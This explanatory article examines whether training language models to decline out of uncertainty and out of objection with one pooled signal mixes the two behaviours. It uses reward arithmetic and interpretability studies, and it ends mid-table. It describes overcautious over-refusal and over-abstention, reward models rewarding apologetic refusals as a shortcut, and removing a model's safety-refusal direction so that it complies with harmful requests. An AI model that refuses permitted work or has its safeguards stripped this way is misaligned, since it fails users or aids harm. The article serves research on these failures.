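# Training a language model to decline out of uncertainty and out of objection with the same signal

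## The kinds of non-compliance and what it means to train them with one signal

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their developers train them to carry out most requests and decline some. Non-compliance is any response that does not carry out a request as asked. A model may not comply because the request is too vague to act on, calls for a fact or tool the model lacks, or seeks help with something harmful. Researchers and developers often call all of these responses "refusal", and sometimes train them with one signal. It is an open question whether this links the behaviours, so that a model taught to refuse harmful requests also starts saying "I don't know" to questions it could answer.

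*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) includes three requests that call for different kinds of non-compliance, each paired with a near-identical request that a model should answer. One asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, although more than one film has that title. Another asks who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, which does not exist. The third asks for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door. If a model responded to all three with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", a simple count would record three correct refusals, even though that reply is sensible only for the lock-picking request.

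For the film, a good response asks which version the user means, or gives the dates of both the 1967 and the 2006 film. Asking the user for missing or ambiguous information is a clarification request, and the model should answer once the user supplies that information. Here, one word is enough. In the answerable twin, the user writes "the 2006 film", and the model should give the date.

For the novel, a good response says that the model knows of no such book. This is knowledge abstention, in which the model says "I don't know" because it cannot answer reliably. The user cannot supply the missing information, but a library catalogue or a search tool could show that the book does not exist, and the model could then say so. Capability refusals are similar, but here the model lacks the tool, access or skill that a task needs, as when a user asks a text-only model for a drawing. Clarification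 requests, knowledge abstention and capability refusals together make up uncertainty-driven non-compliance.

The lock-picking request calls for a safety refusal: the model declines because it judges the request harmful or against policy. Neither a missing detail nor a search engine removes that objection, and a model with better knowledge of locks would only write a more useful burglar's manual. If the user asks for the same thing in other words, the response should stay the same. (Locksmiths and hobbyists might well dispute that this particular request is harmful. Where the line runs is the developer's decision, and the example works for any request on the far side of it.)

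### Two ways of sorting the reasons

The three requests follow a scheme from *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues. It defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and considers the reasons for it from three perspectives. The query perspective covers requests that nobody could answer as they stand, such as incomplete questions ("What causes the symptoms?") and questions that go beyond what anyone knows, like what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. The model knowledge perspective covers requests that have an answer but that this particular model will probably get wrong, such as a question about the occupation of a little-known person. The human values perspective covers requests that may compromise safety, privacy or fairness, and requests for the model's own opinions.

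Wen and colleagues also write the decision as a formula. For a request x and a draft answer y, the designer of a system supplies three scores between 0 and 1. The score a(x) measures how far the request can be answered, c(x, y) measures the model's confidence in its answer, and h measures how well the request and the answer agree with human values. The refusal function r(x, y) runs from 0, where the system returns the answer, to 1, where it declines completely. If any of the three scores is 0, then r = 1. Otherwise a connecting function M, which might be a weighted average or a set of thresholds, combines the scores into a degree of refusal. Because the formula reduces three separate reasons to one number, someone who sees only r = 1 cannot tell whether the request was vague, the model lacked confidence in its answer, or the answer was dangerous.

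von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, start from a simpler cut, between what a model cannot do and what it should not do. Earlier taxonomies had mostly catalogued the "should not" side. Theirs has 16 numbered categories, which they drew up from that literature and from refusals in public training datasets. Six are reasons why a model should not comply: instructions from the developer who deployed it, the law, hazardous information, intellectual property, privacy, and explicit or offensive content. Eight are reasons why it cannot. It may lack the modality (the text model and the drawing) or the skill; the user may have left out necessary context; the event may postdate the training data; the fact may be missing from that data, or unknown to anyone; the question may rest on a false premise; or it may ask for a personal preference that the model does not have.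 The other two numbers go to responses that are not refusals and to an exception for tasks such as translating text that the user supplied.

The two schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Kind of non-compliance | Perspective in the survey | "Cannot" or "should not" category | What should change the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | Query | Cannot: missing context | The missing detail from the user |
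| Knowledge abstention | Model knowledge, or query where nobody knows | Cannot: knowledge cutoff, training data limits, unknown information | A better source, if one exists |
| Capability refusal | Model knowledge | Cannot: modalities, skill level | The tool, access or skill |
| Safety refusal | Human values | Should not: law, hazardous information, privacy and the rest | A different request, beyond a change of wording |

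The taxonomies sometimes classify the same request differently. The survey puts a request for the model's favourite colour under human values, since it treats the model as a person. Von Recum and colleagues class it as a "cannot", because the model has no favourite colour to report. Itai and colleagues treat the *Starlight Reverie* example as a gap in the model's knowledge, but it would fit equally well under false premises, next to the question "Who is the Pope of Maxvorstadt?" Anyone who wants to train each kind of non-compliance differently has to settle such cases first.

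Some requests fit two kinds of non-compliance under any scheme. Von Recum and colleagues tried to make their categories mutually exclusive and gave up, because one can always construct a request that fits several. Their example is a user who asks for a graphic image that breaks the rules from a model that cannot produce images. If a developer later adds an image generator, the objection remains, so a reply that mentioned only the inability would have misled the user about what to expect.

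A more everyday case is a parent asking how much fever medicine to give a child. The model may need the child's weight, it may not reliably remember the dose, and its developer may not want it to act as a doctor. SORRY-Bench, a set of requests for testing safety refusals, has a class for "Potentially Unqualified Advice", which places the parent's question among the objections. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, treats these issues separately. One rule tells the model to give information without giving regulated advice, while separate guidelines cover clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty, according to the list of rules in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A later version (OpenAI, 2025) names incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error and lists expressing uncertainty among the remedies. It lists clarifying questions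 as a remedy for a different risk, that the model acts on wrong assumptions about what the user wants. A good reply to the parent might therefore ask for the weight, give the general guidance and point to the package leaflet or a pharmacist, instead of refusing outright.

### How a model learns to decline

Before this training, a model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a large model not yet trained for chat receives a sentence that stops just before the name of the American president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with fragments of unrelated web text. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in a later phase called post-training, and most of what it learns about declining comes from that phase.

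In supervised fine-tuning, which comes first, developers collect requests, pair each with a target response, and train the model to make that response more likely, word by word. To teach non-compliance, they include targets that don't comply with the request. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the usual method for teaching abstention as constructing suitable responses or replacing existing ones. Wen and colleagues describe a team that replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trained the model on the result. Another team wrote targets for unsafe prompts by combining fixed refusals with safe responses from an existing model. Both teams used the same technique, the first to improve honesty and the second to improve safety.

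Preference training works on judgements of which of two responses is better. People, or other models acting as judges, compare two responses to the same request, and developers commonly use the comparisons to fit a reward model. This is a second model, usually adapted from the first, that reads a request x and a response y and returns a single number R(x, y), the reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

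P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and a response that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Once the reward model fits the recorded judgements, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-reward responses more often. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

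Lambert explains that, in practice, fine-tuning teaches particular words, while preference training compares whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. This matters for abstention because one pair of responses can teach a model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, and another can teach it to prefer a right answer to "I don't know."

Knowledge abstention also has its own measure, calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A developer can then choose a threshold and have the model abstain whenever its confidence falls below it. Wen and colleagues find that methods for encouraging abstention typically work this way, although studies in their survey found models to be overconfident when they stated their confidence in words. They add that confidence is a poor guide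 to whether a request is answerable or acceptable. A model can be almost certain how to pick a lock, and better calibration would not lead it to withhold the method.

### What "the same signal" can mean

A training signal is pooled if it treats every kind of non-compliance as one category, and typed if it depends on the reason for not complying. Pooling can happen in the labels, the wording of the target responses or the reward, and any one of these can be pooled without the others.

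A pooled label records only whether the model declined. Itai and colleagues use one for measurement. A judge model gives each output a 1 if the model abstained and a 0 if it did not, for the film, the novel and the lock alike. This is harmless as long as the label is used only for counting within each kind, but it affects the model's behaviour when developers use it to select or delete training examples. von Recum and colleagues mention public datasets whose makers filter out refusals to get models that do not refuse. A filter based only on whether the model refused or complied can remove useful requests for a missing detail along with needless lectures.

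A pooled phrase is a stock sentence that appears in the target responses for different reasons. In von Recum and colleagues' illustrative examples, "Sorry, I can't help with that" is the response to requests for song lyrics, an erotic story and help creating a dangerous virus. Detailed labels therefore don't guarantee informative wording, although their "cannot" examples are more informative. For instance, a model asked to find the nearest restaurant asks where the user is. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately code whether the model complied, what reason it stated (none, lack of capacity, policy or ethics) and how it phrased the response. The stated reason may not be the real one, since a model can decline a harmful request by claiming that it lacks the ability. Li and colleagues suggest that the stated reason may affect whether users change course, lose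 trust or just rephrase. For training, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement of refusal from the rationale that follows it.

The reward is pooled only when the score for declining does not depend on the reason for declining. An ordinary reward model returns one number, but it takes both the request and the response as input, so it can in principle score the stock sentence high after the lock-picking request and low after the question about *Casino Royale*. An example of a pooled reward is a rule that gives one point for any refusal on a list of requests marked "should decline". Under that rule, the model gets the same reward for replying to the film question with the stock sentence as for asking which film is meant.

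Training with one signal could cause problems through cross-effects, which are changes in one kind of non-compliance caused by training or intervening on another. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that improving one type of refusal may also improve the other, interfere with it or leave it unchanged. Safety training might produce over-abstention, in which a model declines questions it could have answered correctly. Training on "I don't know" might produce over-refusal, in which it treats harmless requests as harmful. Cross-effects can also make a model comply too much. When Itai and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to weaken its safety refusals, it invented an actress for a film character it had previously failed to recognise. But some carry-over might be welcome. Wen and colleagues encourage research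 on abstention as a "meta-capability", a general skill of knowing when to hold back. If such a skill exists, practice in one area should help in the others.

A cross-effect alone does not show that the pooled signal caused it. The kinds of non-compliance might share mechanisms inside the model, so that training one changes the others even when the developer labels each kind separately. A model might also use the requests alone to learn to distinguish the kinds, even though every refusal earns the same reward. To isolate the signal's effect, one could train two copies of a model on the same requests, one with a pooled signal and the other with a typed one, and compare the cross-effects.

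## The case that a pooled signal mixes the behaviours

The copy trained with a pooled signal might behave differently from the other because of how it is rewarded. If declining earns the same score whatever the reason, a developer who raises that score to get more safety refusals also raises it for "I don't know", and a model trained to maximise its score should then do more of both. The arithmetic below shows how large the effect could be. Numbers without a source are illustrative and were chosen to keep the sums easy.

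### The answering threshold

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a factual question correctly. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and declining earns a points. If the model answers, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

Declining earns a for certain, so the model should answer only if

p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

With c = 1 and a = 0, the threshold is 0.5. *TIAR* (2026), which proposes a way to train abstention, derives the same threshold for the common scheme of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), abstaining always earns 0, so the threshold depends only on the penalty for a wrong answer.

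Now suppose the developer finds that the model helps too readily with harmful requests, and raises a from 0 to 0.4. The threshold moves to 1.4 / 2 = 0.7, and the model stops answering questions that it would get right 50 to 70% of the time. At p = 0.6, for example, an answer is worth 0.2 points on average, which beats 0 but loses to 0.4. If a thousand questions were spread evenly across all levels of confidence, 200 would fall in that band, and the model would have answered about 120 of them correctly and 80 wrongly. The developer wanted fewer burglar's manuals and also lost 120 correct answers. (Avoiding 80 wrong ones is worth something, but under the original scoring the trade is a net loss of 40 points.)

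A developer who wants to reduce over-refusal might instead lower a to −0.4. The threshold then drops to 0.3, and the model starts answering questions that it gets wrong more often than right.

The formula also covers safety decisions if p stands for the chance that a request is harmless and c for the penalty for helping with a harmful one. A bonus meant to encourage "I don't know" would then also raise how certain the model must be that a request is harmless before it helps. In both cases the bonus raises the threshold by a / (1 + c), so its effect shrinks as the penalty for a mistake grows. With c = 9, a bonus of 0.4 moves the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.94. Developers presumably want to penalise help with a virus more heavily than a wrong date. If so, a pooled bonus should affect factual answers more than safety decisions.

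Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this reasoning to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests measure accuracy, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Here a and c are both 0 and so is the threshold, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it lower than a fair response that contains factual errors. They think this kind of grading is a main reason why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence.

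Accuracy is itself a pooled score. It gives a request for clarification and "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who selects models by accuracy discourages both kinds of uncertainty-driven non-compliance.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. O4-mini is more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses a point, GPT-5-mini scores much higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2. When GPT-5-mini was told in the question that declining would earn nothing, it declined only 1.5% of the time and its accuracy rose to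 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. So changing the stated scoring can greatly change how often a model declines, even without retraining. These are all factual questions, though, and the result does not show that a reward for safety refusals would have the same effect.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with four options plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for "I don't know" between runs. The table shows their results alongside the threshold that the formula gives for each "I don't know" reward.

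| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold from the formula | Qwen: right / wrong / declined (%) | Granite: right / wrong / declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a reward of −0.5 the formula predicts that a model will never decline, and neither did. Above that, both models declined more as the reward rose. Qwen's last step, from 0 to 0.3, removed about 17 wrong answers per hundred questions and 8 right ones. (The test set had only around 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little.)

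The formula predicts that Granite would keep answering the questions it was sure of, but it declined everything. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse under fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with abstention rising quickly while accuracy fell. The training method compares several responses to the same question, so once they are all "I don't know", they earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. Granite failed in the opposite way on open-ended maths problems. It almost never said "I don't know" before training, and at a reward of −0.25 it still never did, because training had no such responses to reinforce.

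The formula therefore describes an ideal learner, one that accurately estimates its chance of being right and finds the response with the highest expected score. Current models also estimate that chance poorly. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four leading models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below zero and would have done better to abstain every time. A pooled bonus might improve the factual answers of such an overconfident model by accident.

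The most important assumption is that declining earns the same a for every kind of request. If the bonus of 0.4 applied only to harmful requests, and the model could recognise them, its threshold for factual questions would stay at 0.5. Jha and colleagues changed the reward on the exam questions themselves, so their experiment supports the formula but doesn't test this assumption.

### One weight for two kinds of comparison

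In preference training, the reward model infers a, the value of declining, from recorded comparisons, so nobody sets it by hand. The formula given earlier is the Bradley–Terry model, which passes the difference between two rewards through the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting the reward model means choosing R to minimise the average of −ln σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)) over all the pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including that a single number determines preferences and that only the difference between two rewards matters. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

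A simple reward model might register only whether a response declines, and add a fixed weight w if it does. It then predicts that declining beats answering with probability σ(w). Suppose the model is fitted to 100 comparisons between declining and answering. In 60 of them the request is harmful, and declining wins 57 times (95%). The other 40 are factual questions, where declining wins 8 times (20%). Declining therefore wins 65 of the 100 comparisons. The best single weight reproduces this pooled rate, so σ(w) = 0.65 and w = ln(65/35) = 0.62. With a separate weight for each kind of request, the same calculation gives 2.94 for harmful requests and −1.39 for factual questions.

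| Kind of request | How often declining really wins | Separate weight | Shared weight | Prediction with the shared weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 2.94 | 0.62 | 65% | 30 points too low |
| Factual | 20% | −1.39 | 0.62 | 65% | 45 points too high |

In this example, the pooled signal produces both over-abstention and weaker safety refusals. On factual questions, the shared weight has the wrong sign. Judges preferred an answer four times out of five, yet the reward model adds 0.62 points for declining, so a language model trained on that reward would learn to say "I don't know" to questions people wanted it to answer. On harmful requests, the sign is right but the margin has shrunk from 2.94 to 0.62, so a harmful answer that gains an extra point for being thorough and well laid out would outscore the refusal.

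The outcome also depends on the mix of data, which a developer may have chosen for other reasons. If harmful requests made up 20 of the 100 comparisons, declining would win 35% of the time overall, and the shared weight would be −0.62. The reward model would score complying with harmful requests above declining them, even though judges still preferred declining 95% of the time. The weight becomes positive when harmful requests exceed 40% of the data.

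The example assumes that the reward model cannot use the prompt to separate the two kinds. Real reward models take the prompt as input, and the one tested in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave identical responses different scores when only a demographic detail in the prompt changed. A single shared weight is therefore an extreme case, but a reward model still may not make full use of the prompt. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) explains that a reward model can reduce its Bradley–Terry loss by relying on superficial features such as length and tone. Apologetic wording is another such feature. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for these features in RewardBench 2, a set of human preferences for testing reward models. In the safety portion, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds that a response was preferred by 161. A reward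 model trained on data with the same pattern could do well on safety comparisons just by rewarding apologies, without learning when an apology is appropriate.

In some cases reading the prompt would not help. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the judges but is not given to the reward model. For example, when a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child, some judges might be told to compare two responses for safety and prefer the one that declines, while others are told to compare them for usefulness and prefer the one that gives a dose. The labels conflict, but the reward model still has to give each response a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that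 a response beats the alternatives. With only two responses, the one that won more often ranks higher. Whether the model learns to give the dose would then depend on how many judges received each set of instructions.

Their experiment is a fairly close test of pooling on real data. They used a public dataset in which people had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The helpful-only model preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, the harmless-only model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. On ordinary requests, the helpful-only model picked the response that people had found more helpful 72.6% of the time, the harmless-only model 49.5% (no better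 than chance), and the combined model 68.2%.

The combined model received every prompt as input, but its results still fell between those of the other two models, with most of the loss in safety. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues pooled two standards of judgement rather than two reasons for declining, and their helpfulness test does not measure "I don't know" responses separately. Jailbreak prompts also deliberately disguise the request, which makes harm hard for any reward model to recognise from the prompt.

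### What the data leave open

In the worked example, the comparisons contain enough information to separate the two kinds of declining. Separate weights cut the average loss from 0.65 to 0.32, so training should favour them in a reward model that can represent them. The rest of the case concerns data that lack this information.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a mix of requests, rewarding it for declining harmful requests and questions about things that don't exist, such as the novel *Starlight Reverie*, and for answering everyday requests. The model could earn full reward by learning two rules, to decline harmful requests and to decline questions whose answer it doesn't know. It could also learn a general habit of caution and decline whenever a request looks at all risky. Both lead to the same decisions on this data, and they earn the same reward because the reward is a single number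 that doesn't record why declining was right.

A model that learned two separate rules, one for uncertainty and one for objection, would behave differently from a generally cautious model on requests that the developer did not include in training. If a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, the model with two rules would explain how, while the cautious one might refuse because of the word "kill", which would be over-refusal. If a user asks who directed an obscure film, the cautious model might answer "I don't know" even though it could probably name the director, which would be over-abstention. The developer could rule out general caution with contrast examples, which are requests that resemble the ones to decline but deserve an answer. Without them, the training data are underspecified, meaning that they fit several behaviours equally well.

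Underspecification is a problem in reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks, varying only the random seeds. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the same source. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. The tasks did not involve refusals in particular, but the lesson for refusals is that two reward models can look equally good on test data and still differ in how they treat an unfamiliar kind of request.

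That leaves open which behaviour training would produce, and the case for mixing depends on it being the general habit. The best evidence comes by analogy from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful example makes it give malicious responses on unrelated subjects too. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models could learn the narrow behaviour alone when the researchers added a term to the training loss, but the general behaviour reached a lower loss and held up better when the model was disturbed. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a post on the same work, reports that the model returned to the general behaviour when the researchers removed the extra term and continued training. If the same is true of caution, a developer could end up with a generally cautious model without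 ever rewarding general caution. But the experiments used harmful training data and did not test whether general caution is as easy to learn.

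## The case that a model keeps the behaviours apart anyway

A generally cautious model and a model with two separate rules receive the same reward on such data, but training may still produce the two rules more easily. Post-training starts from a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, in which tutorials on picking locks have little in common with questions about obscure novels. If the model already represents these two kinds of request differently, training can link declining to each kind separately, even though both carry the same label.

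### Why one label need not produce one rule

A reward model takes both the request and the response as input, so it can learn a separate weight for declining each kind of request. In the worked example with 100 comparisons, the sign of the shared weight depended on the mix of requests. Separate weights would not change with the mix, because each depends only on how often declining wins among requests of its own kind.

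This result doesn't require anyone to label the reasons for declining. The reward model only has to distinguish the kinds of request by their prompts, and a request for a lock-picking tutorial looks nothing like a question about *Starlight Reverie*. The reward model may still rely on shortcuts, a problem that *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tries to correct.

A similar argument applies to the language model. In a simplified version, its inclination to decline a request x is a score

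s(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers that represents the request inside the model, w is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A training step that rewards declining a harmful request x′ adds a small multiple η of φ(x′) to the weights. The score of any other request x then changes by

Δs(x) = η φ(x′) · φ(x)

If the two lists have the same magnitude, this change equals the change for x′ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the lists. The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With a cosine of 0.05, a step that raises the score for a harmful request by 1 point raises the score for the factual question by only 0.05 points.

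Real training also changes φ, and all requests to a chatbot have at least one thing in common, which is that a user is asking an assistant for something. A reward for declining acts on that common part too, unless the data include enough ordinary requests to counteract this. Still, the formula explains why researchers often measure an angle to find out whether two kinds of refusal are separate.

### Measuring the angle

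A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. Researchers find a refusal direction by averaging the activations over requests the model should decline, then subtracting the average over matched requests it should answer. Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, did this separately for harmful requests and for questions beyond the model's knowledge, using Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

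The two directions had a mean cosine of 0.049 across the layers and a maximum of 0.183, which correspond to angles of about 87 and 79 degrees. Two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably not pure chance. The two directions were also most prominent at different layers. In two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the cosines were −0.039 and 0.123 at the layer most relevant to safety.

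Aaliyan then tested whether the behaviours depend on each other by ablating (removing) the safety direction from the activations and counting refusals again. In the strongest setting, safety refusals fell from 98% to 16% of harmful requests. Knowledge abstention went from 82% to 88%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. If both behaviours had depended on that direction, the model should also have said "I don't know" less often.

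The reverse test was less informative because removing the knowledge direction only weakly affected knowledge abstention. This was despite a simple classifier being able to identify from the activations, without error on held-out examples, which questions called for knowledge abstention. The experiment therefore cannot show whether safety refusals would survive the loss of knowledge abstention. Knowledge abstention may just be harder to disrupt, in which case it would have survived the first test whether or not it shares anything with safety refusal.

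*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT could each be reduced with little or no effect on the other, although it compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, rather than uncertainty with objection. Before any intervention, the model refused every prompt of both kinds. Switching off 250 internal features linked to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Switching off 250 features linked to self-reference cut refusals of questions about the model to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Those figures come from a classifier that looks for typical phrases. Labels from a judge model, which separated formal refusals from evasive replies, showed that the second intervention mostly turned refusals into evasions. By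 those labels, 90% of replies to questions about the model still avoided answering, so the intervention had changed the wording far more than the decision to decline.

### Requests that no one could carry out

The broadest evidence on model size comes from Du and Hu (2026). *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* studies requests that break a formal rule, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, or for the result of a line of Python that can only produce an error. Models often answer anyway, for example by giving 0 for the cotangent. Du and Hu wanted to know whether the models fail to detect the problem or detect it without acting on it.

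Researchers paired impossible maths and code requests with solvable ones and computed a direction that separates the two in each of 11 models, which had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Before measuring, they removed the main ways in which solvable requests differ from each other, such as topic and format. The direction ranked a random impossible request above a random solvable one about 94% of the time, before the model wrote anything. It was nearly perpendicular to the safety refusal direction, with a mean cosine of 0.087 and a range of 0.020 to 0.130.

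Without the step that removes topic and format, the mean cosine rises to 0.240, and one case reached 0.781. Du and Hu attribute about 81% of the larger figure to features that solvable requests share, and regard the smaller one as the better measure of how recognition relates to refusal. That is reasonable for their question, but the larger figure may matter more for cross-effects in training, because a training step acts on the full activations, including topic and format.

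The directions for impossible and harmful requests could also differ simply because maths problems differ from requests for weapons. To check this, Du and Hu computed another direction from impossible requests alone, comparing cases where the model noticed the problem with cases where it answered anyway. This direction was also nearly at right angles to the safety-refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.08. Its cosine with the recognition direction was 0.40, so recognising an impossible request and responding sensibly to it are related but far from identical.

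Adding the recognition direction to the activations made Mistral-7B treat solvable requests as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible ones. The effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those of a random direction. But adding it hardly ever produced phrases such as "I cannot", and unmodified models almost never used such phrases when responding to impossible requests. This separation is bad for users, because training the model to decline dangerous requests has not taught it to decline impossible ones.

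The separation also seems to predate refusal training. Du and Hu compared six chat models with versions that had only been through pretraining, the initial phase of learning from text. The cosine between the directions was low in both, and on average only 0.037 higher in the chat models. If that holds more generally, training with a pooled reward starts from a model that already distinguishes the requests, so the model doesn't have to learn the difference from the labels. The largest increase was 0.110, in Qwen3-8B, so post-training can bring the directions closer, but the comparison doesn't show whether pooled labels were the reason.

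Larger models did not clearly separate the directions better, as the cosines with safety refusal did not fall steadily with size. The 32-billion-parameter model did recognise impossible maths requests somewhat more reliably than the smallest model. This supports the idea that a large enough model will learn to distinguish the conditions by itself, but the cosines do not support it.

### How a model comes to say "I don't know"

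Studies of particular mechanisms suggest why knowledge abstention and safety refusal might respond differently to training. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found one feature that was active mostly on known names and another that was active mostly on unknown ones. For example, the known feature responded to the film title *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown feature responded to the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

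Ferrando and colleagues tested these features on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of them, and removing it greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the features in the base model, before any chat training, which suggests that training the model to say "I don't know" put an existing signal to a new use.

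Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise, and it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. The features behind this reply, which the researchers label "can't answer", seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a sport seemingly at random, on one occasion chess.

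This mechanism also explains a kind of error that a simple confidence threshold does not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he did not write. His name had activated the known-name features, which partly suppressed "can't answer" even though the model did not have the answer.

Recognising a familiar name stops the model from abstaining for lack of knowledge, but a safety refusal starts when the model recognises a danger. When a user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, features for particular dangers activate more general features for harmful requests, and these lead to a refusal. Training could strengthen the link from danger to refusal without changing the link from a familiar name to an answer. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the model learns the separate categories of harm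 in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to refusal.

The two behaviours could still share some features. If the "can't answer" features are active by default, they may also be active on some harmful requests. Rewarding the model for declining those requests could then strengthen them along with the features for harm, and the model would need stronger recognition before it answered an ordinary question. Both replies also tend to begin with "I apologize", so they might share the features that produce those words. Lindsey and colleagues did not test either possibility. They found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their interventions had to be unusually strong to have an effect. For example, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

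### Separate triggers and a common act

Aaliyan's ablation may have removed what triggers a safety refusal but left intact a way of declining that knowledge abstention also uses. If a smoke detector and a burglar sensor share one siren, cutting the smoke detector's wire stops the alarm for fires but not for burglars, even though both used the same siren.

Two directions can have a low cosine and still share a part for declining. Suppose each direction is the sum of this common part and a trigger of its own, with the triggers at right angles to each other and to the common part. If the common part's length is a fraction s of each direction's length, the cosine between the directions is s², so s is the square root of the cosine.

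| Directions compared | Model | Cosine | Common part (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal and knowledge abstention | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mean | 0.049 | 22% |
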